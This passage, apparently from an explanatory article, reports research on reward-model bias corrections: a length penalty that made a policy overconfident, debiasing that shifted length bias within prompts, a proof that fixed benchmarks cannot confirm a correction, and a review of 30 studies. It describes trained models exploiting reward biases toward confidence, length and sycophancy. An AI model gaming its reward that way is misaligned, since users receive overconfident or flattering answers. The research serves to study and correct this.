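| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty had the intended effect on length and did not change accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But the model became overconfident and got many more of the open-ended questions in TriviaQA wrong. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

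Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to favor. A simpler possibility is that the length penalty itself rewards deleting "I'm not sure, but", because doing so shortens the answer. The pressure can also move from another trait to length. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a first attempt to train away sycophancy with GRPO produced very short answers until the researchers imposed a minimum length.

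A length penalty is cruder than Crome or CausalRM, but more refined corrections can also fail. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that removes the correlation between reward and length. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters, because a policy is trained to produce the answers to a prompt that earn the most reward.

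They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes real quality, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. This result applies to benchmarks such as RewardBench. The proof keeps the test answers and reward model fixed and changes only the starting policy for training. Different starting policies produce different answers, so the same correction can help one and harm another.

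Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had gone. In twelve of them, the trained policy gave better answers, but the researchers checked too few other traits to tell whether a different bias had grown. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Even if these tests found no bias, the result would cover only the traits measured.
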